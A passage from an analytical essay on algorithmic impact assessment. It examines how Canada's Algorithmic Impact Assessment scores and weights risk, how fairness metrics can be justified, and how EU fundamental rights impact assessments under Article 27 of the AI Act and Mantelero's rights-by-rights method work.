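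The proposal assumes that certifiers can measure benefit, compare it across systems and attribute it to the AI. These are strong assumptions, and the paper says that no mature, widely adopted set of measures for benefit exists. To answer the objection that certification isn't feasible, the paper points to evidence that companies already produce, such as test results, monitoring logs and incident records. But much of that evidence is about avoiding harm or following procedures. The lowest tier would rely on it, so a basic certificate could show roughly the same things as a well-documented self-assessment, but checked by an outsider. The outside check is still an improvement, provided the certifier doesn't become too close to the companies it examines, a risk the paper recognises.

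Another difficulty is that evidence of real outcomes arrives only once people are using the system, though a limited pilot could supply some of it earlier. A certifier could wait a year, count the frauds the fraud score found and the honest claimants it delayed, and compare both with the results of random checks. Somebody would still have to decide whether the money saved was worth the delays. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want the communities a system serves to define what counts as a benefit, but taxpayers and claimants could both say that the fraud score is supposed to serve them.

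## How do questions, weights and thresholds express values?

A department's duties under Canada's AIA depend on the score. To set the points, officials had to decide how much each answer matters compared with the others. The government publishes the scoring, so anyone can work out what those decisions imply.

### From answers to an impact level

In the version of May 2026, the 65 questions about risk produce a raw impact score of up to 169 points. The Government of Canada divides them among six areas:

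| Area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, the clients, legal authority | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | What it can do, who built it, who is accountable for it | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | Whether staff can explain it, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | The kind of decision it supports | 1 | 8 | 5% |
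| Impact | How severe, lasting and reversible the effects are | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | Personal information, sources, security, bias | 16 | 55 | 33% |

The Government of Canada develops the tool's code in public. Each answer has a fixed weight, which is part of the answer's label in the code. In the project's instructions, for example, a "Yes" labelled "item1-3" adds three points and a "No" labelled "item2-0" adds none.

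The 41 questions about mitigation are worth up to 77 points. Ten of these are for consultation, and the other 67 are for measures such as data checks, audit trails, appeals and privacy protection. The tool takes 15% off the raw score only if a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, so a department with 61 points gets no deduction and one with 62 gets the full 15%.

The final score places the system at one of four levels. The published boundaries are percentages, presumably of the 169 points available, although the government's page doesn't spell this out. On that reading, Level II starts just above 42 points, Level III just above 84 and Level IV just above 126. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat attaches duties to each level in its directive. These are some of the main ones in the 2024 text, which the government has since amended:

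| Level | Score | Can the system decide alone? | Staff training | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | Yes | None | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | Yes | Documentation | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | No, a person makes the final decision | Documentation and courses | Deputy head, the official who runs the department |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | No, a person makes the final decision | Documentation, recurring courses and a check that staff completed them | Treasury Board |

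Peer review needs at least one qualified expert at Level II and at least two at the top level. At Level I, the department doesn't have to tell people in advance that software is involved, and it only has to publish a general explanation of common decisions. At higher levels, it must explain a refusal to the person refused. At every level, the department must test the system, monitor its results and tell people how they can challenge a decision.

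### Three worked cases

A hypothetical system that scores all 52 points for impact and none anywhere else would have permanent effects on people's rights, health and income, as bad as the form can record. But 52 is only 31% of 169, so the system would be at Level II and could decide cases without any human involvement. It would need 33 points from other areas before a person had to make the final decision, and 75 before the Treasury Board had to approve it. No real system would score quite like this, because software that affects people's rights nearly always uses data about them. Still, under these weights the most severe impact possible isn't enough to put a system in the upper half of the scale.

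A system with a raw score of 90 is at 53%, or Level III. If the department has at least 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 76.5, which is 45%, or Level II. A person no longer has to make the final decision, and the deputy head no longer has to approve the system. The same applies to every raw score from 85 to 99. For departments that earn it, the deduction in effect raises the boundaries between levels from 25%, 50% and 75% to about 29%, 59% and 88%.

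The deduction has some logic, since a department with good records and well-tested data will probably catch more mistakes. But the measures that earn it may not do the same job as the duties it removes. For example, a department could earn some of the points with a log of software changes and a privacy assessment, neither of which replaces having an official look at the case.

The questions in Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment also depend on when the department answers them. At the design stage, many of the mitigation questions are about plans, such as whether the department *will* have a process for testing its data for bias (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 2025). Only the second questionnaire, before launch, covers whether that process exists.

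The third case is consultation, which accounts for 10 of the 77 points (13%) that count towards the deduction. A department that consults nobody can still get the other 67 points (87%) and earn the full deduction. It could even lose another five points and still qualify. The 2025 wording includes questions about whether the department consulted the clients whom the system affects most and those whom it harms. These are good questions, but a department can answer no to both and lose few points. Someone who thinks people should have a say in systems that affect them would make consultation a condition of going ahead, whereas here it only counts towards the deduction.

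### What the weights treat as important

The maximum score for data is higher than the maximum for impact. This can be defended because several of the data questions concern causes of harm, such as biased or unrepresentative training data, leaks of personal information, and records from different sources that don't match. But other data questions are about IT arrangements, such as whether the system connects to other systems. A complicated set of connections can therefore add as much to the score as a serious effect on somebody's life.

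The single question about the type of decision has eight boxes in the 2025 wording, including immigration, social benefits, criminal investigations and permits, and officials tick all that apply. The maximum is eight points, so each box is probably worth one. If so, software that helps investigate crimes scores the same on this question as software that helps issue commercial fishing licences. A system could get all eight points only by doing everything from drug regulation to debt collection. No department will build such a system, but the eight points still count towards the 169-point maximum, which makes every real system's percentage slightly lower.

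The tool also adds up effects that have little in common. The form has separate questions about rights; equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy; health; economic interests; and ecosystems. Each has four possible answers, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". Suppose these were worth one to four points. A system with a very high impact on health and little on anything else would score 8 on the five questions, and a system with a moderate impact on all five would score 10. Adding the scores therefore ranks several moderate problems above one that might kill somebody. A different rule could set a minimum impact level for any system with a "very high" answer, which would express the view that some harms are too serious to be offset by low scores elsewhere.

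Changing a verb can change how much a harm counts, even when the points stay the same. In version 0.10.0 of the tool, officials had to judge what the impacts on people "will likely be". In the 2025 wording, they judge what the impacts "may be". An improbable disaster would count for little under the first version and much more under the second.

One of the risk questions is whether the project is in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation. A yes is a warning that people have already found something to worry about. But the question also gives a lower risk score to a system nobody has noticed than to an identical one that journalists have written about, so it comes closer to measuring risk to the department than risk to the public.

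A points system is particularly poor at ruling out things a government should never do, because enough low scores on other questions can always bring down the total. In autumn 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed a separate list of unacceptable uses, such as police action against people based only on a predicted probability of crime. It also proposed a new question on whether a system's effectiveness in meeting clients' needs exceeded its potential impacts. Departments would have had to state whether the system was worth having, but the question does not appear in the spring 2025 wording.

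### When nobody knows the answer

Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But it can understate risk on the risk questions, where the mildest answer has the lowest score.

Two agencies might each plan to use the invented fraud score. One studies the effects of late payments, finds that they push some claimants into debt, and records a high impact on economic interests. The other has never studied these effects and, following the instruction, records little to no impact. The second agency gets a lower assessment score and may get lighter duties. If an unknown answer counted as the highest risk instead, the second agency would have a strong reason to study the effects.

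One argument for the existing rule is that a team at the design stage can't know everything, and treating every gap as a grave risk would put many harmless projects at Level III. Another is that departments repeat the questionnaire before launch, when they should know more. But some things, such as the long-term effects on claimants, may still be unknown by then, and the rule doesn't require anyone to investigate them.

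The 2025 wording improves on some of this. For a few questions, such as whether the training data represents the clients and whether it contains biases that could lead to discrimination, officials can choose "Unsure" and must then explain why. The text doesn't give the points for that answer. The general instruction to pick the lowest-scoring option was still in place in May 2026, so a team that doesn't know the answer to one of these questions could reasonably wonder whether to choose "Unsure" or the lowest-scoring answer.

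### A published assessment with 30 points

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how the scoring works on a real system. The department used version 0.10.0 of the tool, which had fewer questions than the 2026 version, so the percentages above don't apply to it.

The system helps with employment insurance, Canada's benefit for people who have lost their jobs. When new information arrives about a claim, officials have to recalculate the payment. These recalculations have produced about 300,000 work items a year since 2013, rising to more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a model to predict whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. Officials could then close the claims with no expected change and concentrate on the rest.

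The raw score was 30, which put the system at Level I. Data contributed 18 points, impact nine, the reasons for automation two and the type of decision one. Within data, the system scored four points each for using personal information, drawing on several sources and connecting to other IT systems. Those 12 points exceed the total for impact. Seven of the nine impact points came from choosing the mildest answer, because in that version even "little to no impact" scored one.

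The department had 29 mitigation points, only one of them for consultation. It had consulted its own lawyers and other internal teams but nobody outside the federal government. Nothing was deducted from the raw score, so the current score was the same.

The impact answers are debatable. The department rated the effect on people's economic interests as little to none, and explained that the model identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90%. If that means nine in ten of the claims it closes needed no change, the benefit was too high or too low in the other one in ten. The department says the worst case is that someone who is owed more money doesn't get it.

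Officials check a random selection of these claims and recalculate any claim when the claimant inquires. These safeguards are sensible, but people who don't know they are underpaid have no reason to inquire, and at Level I the department doesn't have to tell them that software was involved.

The written explanations are weaker. Officials had to explain why the impact on rights would be small, why the impact on equality and privacy would be small, and why the effects would be brief. They gave the same paragraph all three times, about reducing the backlog and officers' workload, and used it again under three other questions. The paragraph may be true, but it isn't about rights or privacy. It also doesn't affect the score, because only the multiple-choice answers carry points.

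Two other answers seem to contradict each other. In the data section, the department answered that the system connects to other IT systems. In the mitigation section, it earned a point for answering that the information is used in a closed system with no connections to other systems. There may be an explanation, but the tool accepted both answers.

A peer reviewer would probably have asked about this, since the Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist* includes questions on whether the documents support a department's answers and whether any errors point to a different impact level. But a department whose answers mistakenly produce a Level I rating doesn't have to go through peer review, the review most likely to find the error.

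Another published form, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, appears to cover the same model, but gives it a lower raw score (27, compared with the first form's 30) and a higher level, Level II. If the levels are based on percentages of the maximum score, 27 exceeds 25% only if the maximum is below 108, while 30 stays within 25% only if the maximum is at least 120. So the two forms almost certainly used different scales, and the model needed a peer review only under the one that rated it Level II.

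### The case for a score

Despite these problems, scoring has advantages over an open-ended report. Two departments that give the same answers on the same version get the same duties, whether or not their managers care about AI ethics. Scoring can also make duties proportionate to risk. The start page of version 0.10.0 of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* estimates that its roughly 80 questions take at least 35 minutes to answer. That is a small burden for a system that sorts paperwork, and riskier systems then get more attention.

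Public weights also give critics something precise to object to. In a written assessment, an official might treat data security as more important than claimants' income without saying so, and readers would have to guess. In Canada's tool, they can look up the maximum score for each area and argue that it should be different. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports that the designers have repeatedly re-evaluated the tool and updated its criteria. An earlier version described by the Government of Canada had 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation, with the same percentage boundaries.

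The tool always converts a given answer into the same number of points, but people may disagree about whether a five-week delay is a "moderate" or a "high" impact. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported an early criticism that the impact score left room for interpretation. Adding questions doesn't fix this unless they come with clearer definitions. Scores are also difficult to compare over time, as the scores of 27 and 30 show, so departments should always publish the tool's version and maximum score next to the result.

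A score seems useful for deciding which systems need a closer look. It is much less suitable as an estimate of how much harm a system will do, but people who see "little to no impact" on a government form may well read it as one.

### How to justify a measure

In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) ask how to defend the choice of measures in an impact assessment, which is a separate question from whether the numbers are accurate. Navigation apps, for example, made individual journeys as short as possible. It took years before anyone dealt with the effects on other people, including a large rise in traffic on residential streets and longer journeys on average.

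Even if an assessment reports every available measure of fairness, someone still has to decide which result matters most. Mathematicians have proved that in virtually all cases a system can't do as well as possible on all the common measures at once.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's answer comes from conceptual engineering, a branch of philosophy that tries to improve the concepts people use. Astronomers did something similar when they redefined "planet". The method has two steps:

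1. **From concept to conception.** A concept is a broad value such as fairness, and a conception is a specific interpretation of it. To choose one, assessors work out what the concept is for in that setting. Fairness in a court may require consistent procedures, while fairness in healthcare may be more about who can get treatment.
2. **From conception to metric.** Assessors break the conception down into things they can measure, decide how much each should count, and give reasons for those weights.

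The first step is about the purpose a concept should serve, which may differ from how people use it. If a society punishes some groups more harshly in the name of justice, an assessor shouldn't build that practice into a measure of justice.

Canada's officials had to do something like the second step when they set their points. The Government of Canada explains the weights in one sentence, saying that each question's value depends on the level of risk it introduces or mitigates. That may be how officials chose the numbers, but it doesn't give a reason why questions about data should be able to add more risk than questions about impact, and Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's method would require one.

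A single measure of a value is rarely enough. An employer who hired by lottery would give every applicant the same chance of a job, but most applicants would still find this unfair because it ignores merit. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp would split fairness here into the fairness of the result and the fairness of the procedure, and measure both. They warn against splitting a concept unless its parts serve different purposes.

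### When two measures of fairness disagree

The main example is a bank that uses software to approve loans. One measure of fairness, demographic parity, compares how often different groups get a loan. Another compares the groups' false positive rates, which here means the share of people unable to repay a loan who get one anyway.

Equal false positive rates can conflict with equal approval rates. Suppose two groups have 100 loan applicants each, and 80 would repay in the first group and 40 in the second. If the software predicts this perfectly and the bank lends to everyone who would repay and no one else, the false positive rate is zero in both groups, but the first group gets loans twice as often. To equalise the approval rates at 60%, the bank would have to refuse 20 people in the first group who would repay and lend to 20 in the second who would default. The false positive rate would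 then be a third in the second group (20 of the 60 who would default) and still zero in the first.

Better software can't resolve this, because it was already perfect. The bank has to decide what fairness means for loans.

Buijsman had previously answered this with John Rawls's theory of justice, in which inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst off. On this view, the bank should focus on the outcome that harms disadvantaged applicants most. Lydia Liu and colleagues simulated lending over time and found that equal approval rates could harm the disadvantaged group, because many of its members got loans they couldn't afford. A default can leave someone considerably worse off than a refusal, so the bank should compare false positives.

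The same theory leads to different measures in other settings. In medical diagnosis, missing an illness may be the most harmful mistake, so false negatives could matter more. In hiring, Rawls's principle of equal opportunity comes first, and the assessor would check whether factors such as social class affect an applicant's chance of getting the job.

The reasoning is clear, and each step can be challenged. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge that the original argument relied on Rawls's influence in current debates and never defended the choice of his theory. The evidence about defaults comes from simulations. Someone could also object that the second group's lower repayment rate may result from past discrimination, and that a measure that takes this rate as given does nothing to correct it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp would probably reply that loans people can't repay are a poor remedy, and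 that Rawls's theory also calls for things a lending measure doesn't capture, such as better education and social programmes.

Two reasonable conceptions of fairness can lead to opposite conclusions about the same insurance premiums. Suppose one group of drivers costs an insurer $600 a year per person and another costs $400. If fairness means sharing all risks equally, which Joachim Baumann and Michele Loi call risk solidarity, everyone should pay $500. Health insurance often works this way. If fairness means that people with similar risks share the cost of bad luck, which they call chance solidarity, the groups should pay $600 and $400, as in most car insurance.

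The fraud score raises the same issue. Suppose a fifth of the claims it flags turn out to be fraudulent, both among claimants with irregular work and among everyone else. A flag is then equally likely to be correct in both groups, and chance solidarity would support that measure. But an honest claimant with irregular work has about a one in six chance of a delay, compared with about one in 50 for other honest claimants. Rawls's theory would direct attention to those delays if claimants with irregular work are among the poorest and a late payment hurts them more than anything else the system does.

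Canada's 2025 wording comes close to this question. Before launch, officials must say whether they found differences in how the system performs for different groups and, if so, answer yes or no on whether the difference is justified. They also describe the difference and the steps and metrics they used to deal with bias. But they don't have to say what they mean by fairness or why their metric fits it. An agency could truthfully report that its flags are equally reliable for both groups and never mention the delays.

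Buijsman and Veluwenkamp expect disputes over conceptions to remain difficult. They advise assessors to state which conception they chose and why. An agency could still choose the most convenient one, but it would have to defend that choice in public. This explanation would also be easy to add to Canada's form, which already has dozens of text boxes.

The overall score could also be split in two, because it serves two purposes. It determines how much technical and managerial supervision a project needs, so it makes sense to count complicated data and connections to other systems. It also determines whether a person must make the final decision and who is entitled to an individual explanation. Those protections should depend on how the decision affects people, however simple the database is. With two separate scores, a system with severe effects and simple data could get strict protections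 for the people it affects, and a harmless system with complicated data could get a good IT review.

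## What changes when fundamental rights are the standard?

Canada's points system lets a low score on one question offset a high score on another. Assessments based on fundamental rights aim to prevent this by having assessors judge the effect on each right separately. In the EU, these rights come mainly from the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has had the same legal force as the EU's treaties since 2009. It covers privacy and equal treatment, but also less obvious subjects such as consumer protection and fair working conditions.

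### Why rights and not ethical principles?

Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, developed much of the argument for using fundamental rights as the standard and designed the assessment method that several European bodies now use.

One argument for using fundamental rights as the standard is that courts enforce them. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined data from many agencies to look for welfare fraud. The court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders couldn't check how the system worked. An ethics guideline on transparency alone would not have given the people who sued a case.

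When fundamental rights are the standard, judges have already settled some of the questions an assessor faces. EU law once let insurers charge men and women different premiums if the statistics supported it. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down that provision, and insurers had to stop the practice from December 2012. An assessor looking at an insurer's prices therefore doesn't have to work out a theory of fairness between the sexes. But there are still few rulings about AI, so for less familiar factors, such as which phone a customer owns, the assessor has to argue by analogy.

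Rights also restrict how far an organisation can harm some people because others benefit. The Charter allows limits on most rights, but only if the limits have a basis in law, leave the core of the right intact, and are necessary and proportionate to a legitimate goal. Catching benefit fraud is a legitimate goal, but an agency that used the invented fraud score would also have to explain why it couldn't catch the same fraud with less harm to claimants with irregular work.

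The argument from legal force is weaker for companies. The Charter binds EU institutions, and national authorities when they apply EU law. Private companies mostly encounter these rights through ordinary laws, such as those on data protection and equal treatment, and these laws have gaps.

Mantelero wants to keep ethical review. The 2026 advice for EU-funded researchers separates two questions: whether an AI system fits the ethical values of the groups it will affect, and whether it respects people's rights. Its example is companion robots that help to educate children. The values such a robot conveys could affect the right to education, the rights of the child and freedom of thought. But parents might reasonably dislike a robot that violates nobody's rights, and ethical review should deal with that objection.

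Using fundamental rights as the standard doesn't make assessments fully predictable. Mantelero warns applicants that reviewers may reach different conclusions about very similar projects. Such disagreement is normal in legal work, but it means the advantage of rights over ethical principles is one of degree.

### What Article 27 requires

*Article 27* of the EU AI Act applies to the high-risk uses of AI listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring, education, policing and access to public benefits. Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must assess all of these uses except systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. Other companies must do an assessment only if they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

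So a bank has to assess its credit scoring software but not its hiring software, although the Act classes both as high-risk. A car insurer doesn't have to assess its pricing at all. The fraud score would probably be covered, because a public agency would use it in decisions about benefits.

Before first using the system, the deployer must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose
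- how long and how often it will use it
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the provider has disclosed
- how people will oversee the system
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

This list is rather thin for a rights assessment. It contains no catalogue of rights to check and no scale for judging a risk. It also doesn't require the deployer to consider a less harmful alternative, although a court applying the necessity test would look for one.

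*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* traces how legislators narrowed the duty to carry out this assessment. The European Parliament's 2023 version covered deployers of any high-risk system except those used in critical infrastructure. It would also have required deployers to assess foreseeable effects on the environment, and to not use a system if they couldn't find a way to mitigate its risks.

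The final text also lets a deployer, in similar cases, rely on an earlier assessment or on one that the provider carried out, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* page. This saves a small town from repeating work that a larger city has already done. Relying on the provider's assessment is riskier, because the provider may know little about the people in that town.

After finishing the assessment, the deployer has to send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The deployer only has to notify the authority and doesn't have to wait for approval. The authority can look into a worrying assessment, and national bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask for the documents, but neither has to respond to every assessment. If something relevant changes while the system is in use, the deployer must update the information.

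### The Commission's draft template

The duty starts on 2 December 2027. Deployers will have to use a standard questionnaire, which the European Commission published in draft on 16 November 2026. The Commission's AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The Commission says the questions follow the structure of the list in Article 27 and take deployers through the assessment step by step. It also plans an online version that deployers can fill in on its AI Act website.

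The questionnaire comes with a draft explanatory notice that gives guidance on, among other things, which deployers must do an assessment, when they must do it, and how their duty relates to the provider's. This is useful because a school or hospital that buys software may not know whether the Act treats it as a deployer with this duty.

The deployer still has to supply the facts and the judgement. For example, only a bank knows which customers it turns away and what happens when they complain. A standard form can ensure that every deployer addresses the same topics, and it makes the answers easier to compare. But two banks with the same evidence may still disagree about whether a risk is serious, because the Act doesn't define when a risk is too serious.

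The public can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. The Commission also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the form on one of their own systems. It promised to aim for a balanced mix of countries, sizes and uses if it had to choose among volunteers. The trial is a sensible way to check whether people can understand the questions. Reluctant organisations are unlikely to volunteer, though, so it is a poor test of how they will answer.

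### Judging each right separately

Mantelero's note of May 2026 offers the kind of scale that Article 27 lacks. In *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, Luis Rijo (2026), who runs the trade news site PPC Land, reports that the assessor rates the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high. The method uses no numerical scores and doesn't average across rights. The note has no legal force, though under its checklist, ethics reviewers should request an assessment if a proposal lacks one.

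The rating for each right combines four judgements, which Mantelero's 2024 paper explains more fully:

- **Probability:** how likely is the harm?
- **Exposure:** how much of the affected population could it reach?
- **Gravity:** how serious would it be for them?
- **Effort:** how hard would it be to overcome the harm or reverse it?

Probability and exposure give the likelihood, and gravity and effort give the severity. Likelihood and severity then give the overall level for that right. At each stage, the assessor looks up the result in a four-by-four table.

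Avoiding numbers makes sense here because calling the levels 1 to 4 would suggest that a "very high" harm is four times as bad as a "low" one, and nobody has measured that. But the tables contain value judgements too. Somebody had to decide, for instance, how a small chance of harming nearly everyone compares with a large chance of harming a few people.

### A bank's credit score

Suppose 44,000 people who would repay a loan apply to a bank each year. Its loan officers wrongly refuse 10% of them, or 4,400 people. New credit scoring software would wrongly refuse 3,600. But 4,000 of the 44,000 are recent immigrants with short credit histories, and the software would wrongly refuse 1,200 of them instead of 400. Among everyone else, wrongful refusals would fall from 4,000 to 2,400. As with the fraud score, the numbers are invented.

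The bank's team might rate three of the rights like this:

| Right | Likelihood | Severity | Overall | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | High | High | High | Good applicants from one group face refusal five times as often as others |
| Protection of personal data | Medium | Medium | Medium | The software uses detailed records of people's spending |
| Consumer protection | Low | Low | Low | Applicants get clear terms and a quick answer |

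If the team turned these levels into numbers and averaged them, the result would be "medium". It could lower the average further by adding rights that a credit score hardly affects, such as freedom of assembly. Under Mantelero's method, the "high" rating remains no matter how many such rights the team adds.

Under this method, a bank that wanted a lower rating could still try to get one through its choice of population when rating exposure. Exposure looks low if the population is all applicants, because recent immigrants are a small minority of them, but very high if it is recent immigrants alone, because nearly all of them face the higher risk. The second choice fits the right to non-discrimination better, since discrimination is by definition a harm to a particular group.

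A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice is relevant to the data protection row. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplies scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision under EU data protection law if the lender relies heavily on the score. The bank therefore can't dismiss the issue just because an employee signs each refusal.

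The team then looks for mitigations. Suppose loan officers use payslips and rent receipts to double-check every refusal of an applicant with a short credit history, and this cuts wrongful refusals in that group from 1,200 to 500. The team rates the risk to the right again, and the result is the residual risk. It also considers a question from discrimination law, whether a less harmful option would serve the bank as well. In this example, loan officers could handle these applications from the start. They would wrongly refuse 400 people, and the bank could still use the software for everyone else.

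Even then, the bank would wrongly refuse recent immigrants more often than other applicants (10% compared with 6%). It could remove that gap by giving up the software, but this would add 1,600 wrongful refusals without helping any recent immigrants. Someone still has to judge whether the remaining difference is justified, because the four levels don't determine that.

*Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, by Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, combines a questionnaire with a matrix to give each right a numerical score, and tries the method on a case called LoanLens. Seven of the paper's ten contributors worked at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, two at Bocconi University and one at the Católica Global School of Law.

 

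A number for each right is easier to track over time, which matters to a bank that runs hundreds of models. Using numbers doesn't have to mean that one right can offset another, as long as nobody adds them up. Keeping the rights separate therefore seems more important than avoiding numbers.

### Catalonia, the Netherlands and the Council of Europe

The Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT) uses a model developed by a working group under Mantelero. The authority presented the model in January 2025 with four real cases, and released free software for it on 7 October 2026. According to Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, users describe the AI system, select the rights it affects, give four ratings for each right, add mitigations and get a recalculated residual risk. The program exports the result as a report.

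With the software, a small organisation doesn't have to design its own tables. The software can't verify that the ratings are honest, and APDCAT states that the results depend on what the organisation enters. The initial selection of rights is also a weak point, because any right the team fails to select won't be rated.

FRAIA, the Dutch assessment, relies more on discussion. A team first works through why it wants the algorithm, what data and methods it will use, and how staff will use the output. The fourth and last part covers rights and follows the steps a judge might take. The team identifies the right and how seriously the algorithm would infringe it, then considers whether the algorithm would achieve its goal, whether a milder option exists, and whether the goal justifies the infringement. These steps are closer to the legal test than a risk table is, but a team may be attached to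 its project by the time it reaches the rights part.

HUDERIA has the widest scope, since it also covers democracy and the rule of law. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. It begins with a context analysis, which helps decide how much further work a system needs. The other elements are consultation with the people affected, the assessment itself and a mitigation plan. Assessors consider how serious and how likely a harm is, how many people it affects and whether they can recover from it, much as in Mantelero's method. An earlier proposal for HUDERIA included a "risk index number", the kind of figure that Mantelero avoids.

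### Harms that belong to nobody in particular

Rights mostly belong to individuals, so they are an awkward way to describe damage spread thinly over a whole society. No single applicant can complain that a credit model uses a lot of electricity, or that people in general have become more cautious because banks study their spending. The Charter's article on the environment sets a goal for EU policy but doesn't give individuals a right they can enforce.

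Defenders can reply that rights cover more than critics assume. Rijo notes that the examples in Mantelero's 2026 note draw on 35 articles of the Charter. Courts have also extended older rights to new problems. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by doing too little about climate change. But the court accepted an association's complaint and rejected those of four individual women, which shows how hard it is to treat such harm as a violation of one person's rights.

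The reply works better for groups than for the environment. An assessor can fairly easily describe discrimination against immigrants in terms of rights. It would be simpler to cover energy use with a separate environmental question, as the Parliament proposed.

Rating rights one at a time can also hide harm that comes from a combination of disadvantages. For example, the bank might find acceptable results for immigrants and for disabled people but never check applicants who are both. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, examine the EU's assessment with this problem in mind and argue that AI can affect more than the 23 rights the Act identifies.

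### Can a deployer do a judge's work?

Judges who decide whether a limit on a right is proportionate have legal training, hear both sides and have no stake in the result, but a bank's compliance team may have none of these advantages. FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), based on interviews with providers, deployers and experts in several EU countries, found that many people in the field don't know how to assess risks to rights systematically.

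The main reply is that the bank has to make this decision anyway. If it launches the software without an assessment, it has still decided that the effect on immigrants is acceptable, but without thinking about it or writing it down. Courts can overrule the bank later, and a written assessment gives them something to examine.

That is a good reason to require an assessment, but it doesn't make the bank better at doing one. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) asked for assessors with expertise in rights and for benchmarks grounded in human rights standards. Benchmarks would probably help most, because a small deployer can follow a worked example even if it can't afford a human rights lawyer.

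Handing the task to data protection staff doesn't solve this. Mantelero writes, in a note quoted by Rijo, that using data protection categories to justify the decision "largely obscures the rationale of the assessment" for other rights. In the bank's case, a privacy team might treat the wrongful refusals as a data accuracy problem.

### Rights in a product-safety law

The AI Act borrows much of its structure from EU rules on products such as toys and machinery. The provider checks the product against a set of requirements and reduces the risks to an acceptable level before putting it on the market. Critics think this is the wrong model for rights. A manufacturer can accept that one toaster in a million will be faulty, but a court doesn't excuse discrimination because it happens rarely. Courts also decide whether someone violated a right, rather than rating the violation as low, medium or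 high.

This objection is right about courts but less convincing about assessments. Before a system is in use, nobody knows whose rights it will violate, so an assessor can only estimate probabilities. The levels help the bank decide what to fix first, but they become a problem if it treats a "medium" rating as permission for some discrimination.

Article 27 also corrects a weakness of the product model. The provider's checks must cover risks to fundamental rights, but a provider can't foresee every setting where people will use its software. A credit model that is harmless in a town with six banks could be ruinous in a town with one. Only the deployer can notice this, so it makes sense to give the deployer its own duty. A product regulator may lack the expertise to judge what deployers send in, and the Act leaves it to each country to staff its authority well.

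### The deployers that don't have to do it

*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. The exemption for private employers is the hardest to defend. Losing a job opportunity can hurt someone at least as much as being refused a loan, and an applicant rejected by a company's software has the same right to equal treatment as one rejected by a ministry's.

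The reasons for a narrow duty would support a lighter duty for small firms, but they don't justify exempting a company with 100,000 employees. One reason is that assessments cost money, and a small firm that buys standard hiring software may have little to add to what the provider already knows. Another is that private employers have other duties under the Act, such as human oversight, and often have to do a data protection assessment.

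The exemptions could also grow in practice. FRA warns that parts of the Act could be read in ways that limit protection. One such part is the exception for listed systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task and don't profile people. A provider that describes its software as only preparing a decision may conclude that it isn't high-risk, and then even a public agency using it would have no duty to assess it under Article 27.

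## Who decides which impacts count?

A team that assesses an AI system against fundamental rights still has to choose which rights to rate and whose account of the system to believe. In *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024) argue that these choices make impact assessment political. Whoever runs an assessment influences which effects the team looks for, which values it prioritizes, and how it resolves conflicts between them.

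The managers of the hypothetical benefits agency answer for public money, so they will think of missed fraud without prompting. A claimant would be more likely to think of how to pay the rent if a payment came late. If the managers write the assessment, even in good faith, they may well mention late payments, but probably as a drawback to weigh against the savings.

Kieslich and colleagues object that the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, largely let technology companies decide which risks are "reasonably foreseeable". Companies may concentrate on the risks that are cheapest to fix. Most assessments of generative AI rely on published research, company reports or expert opinion, and experts can miss harms they have never experienced.

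But experts notice things that other people can't. A claimant can't know that the fraud-scoring model was trained on ten-year-old records. Someone also has to narrow the list eventually, because a list of everything anyone fears would be useless. The argument is therefore best read as a case for hearing from more people before narrowing the list. Kieslich and colleagues want to add to existing assessments rather than replace them.

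### Who took part in the early tools

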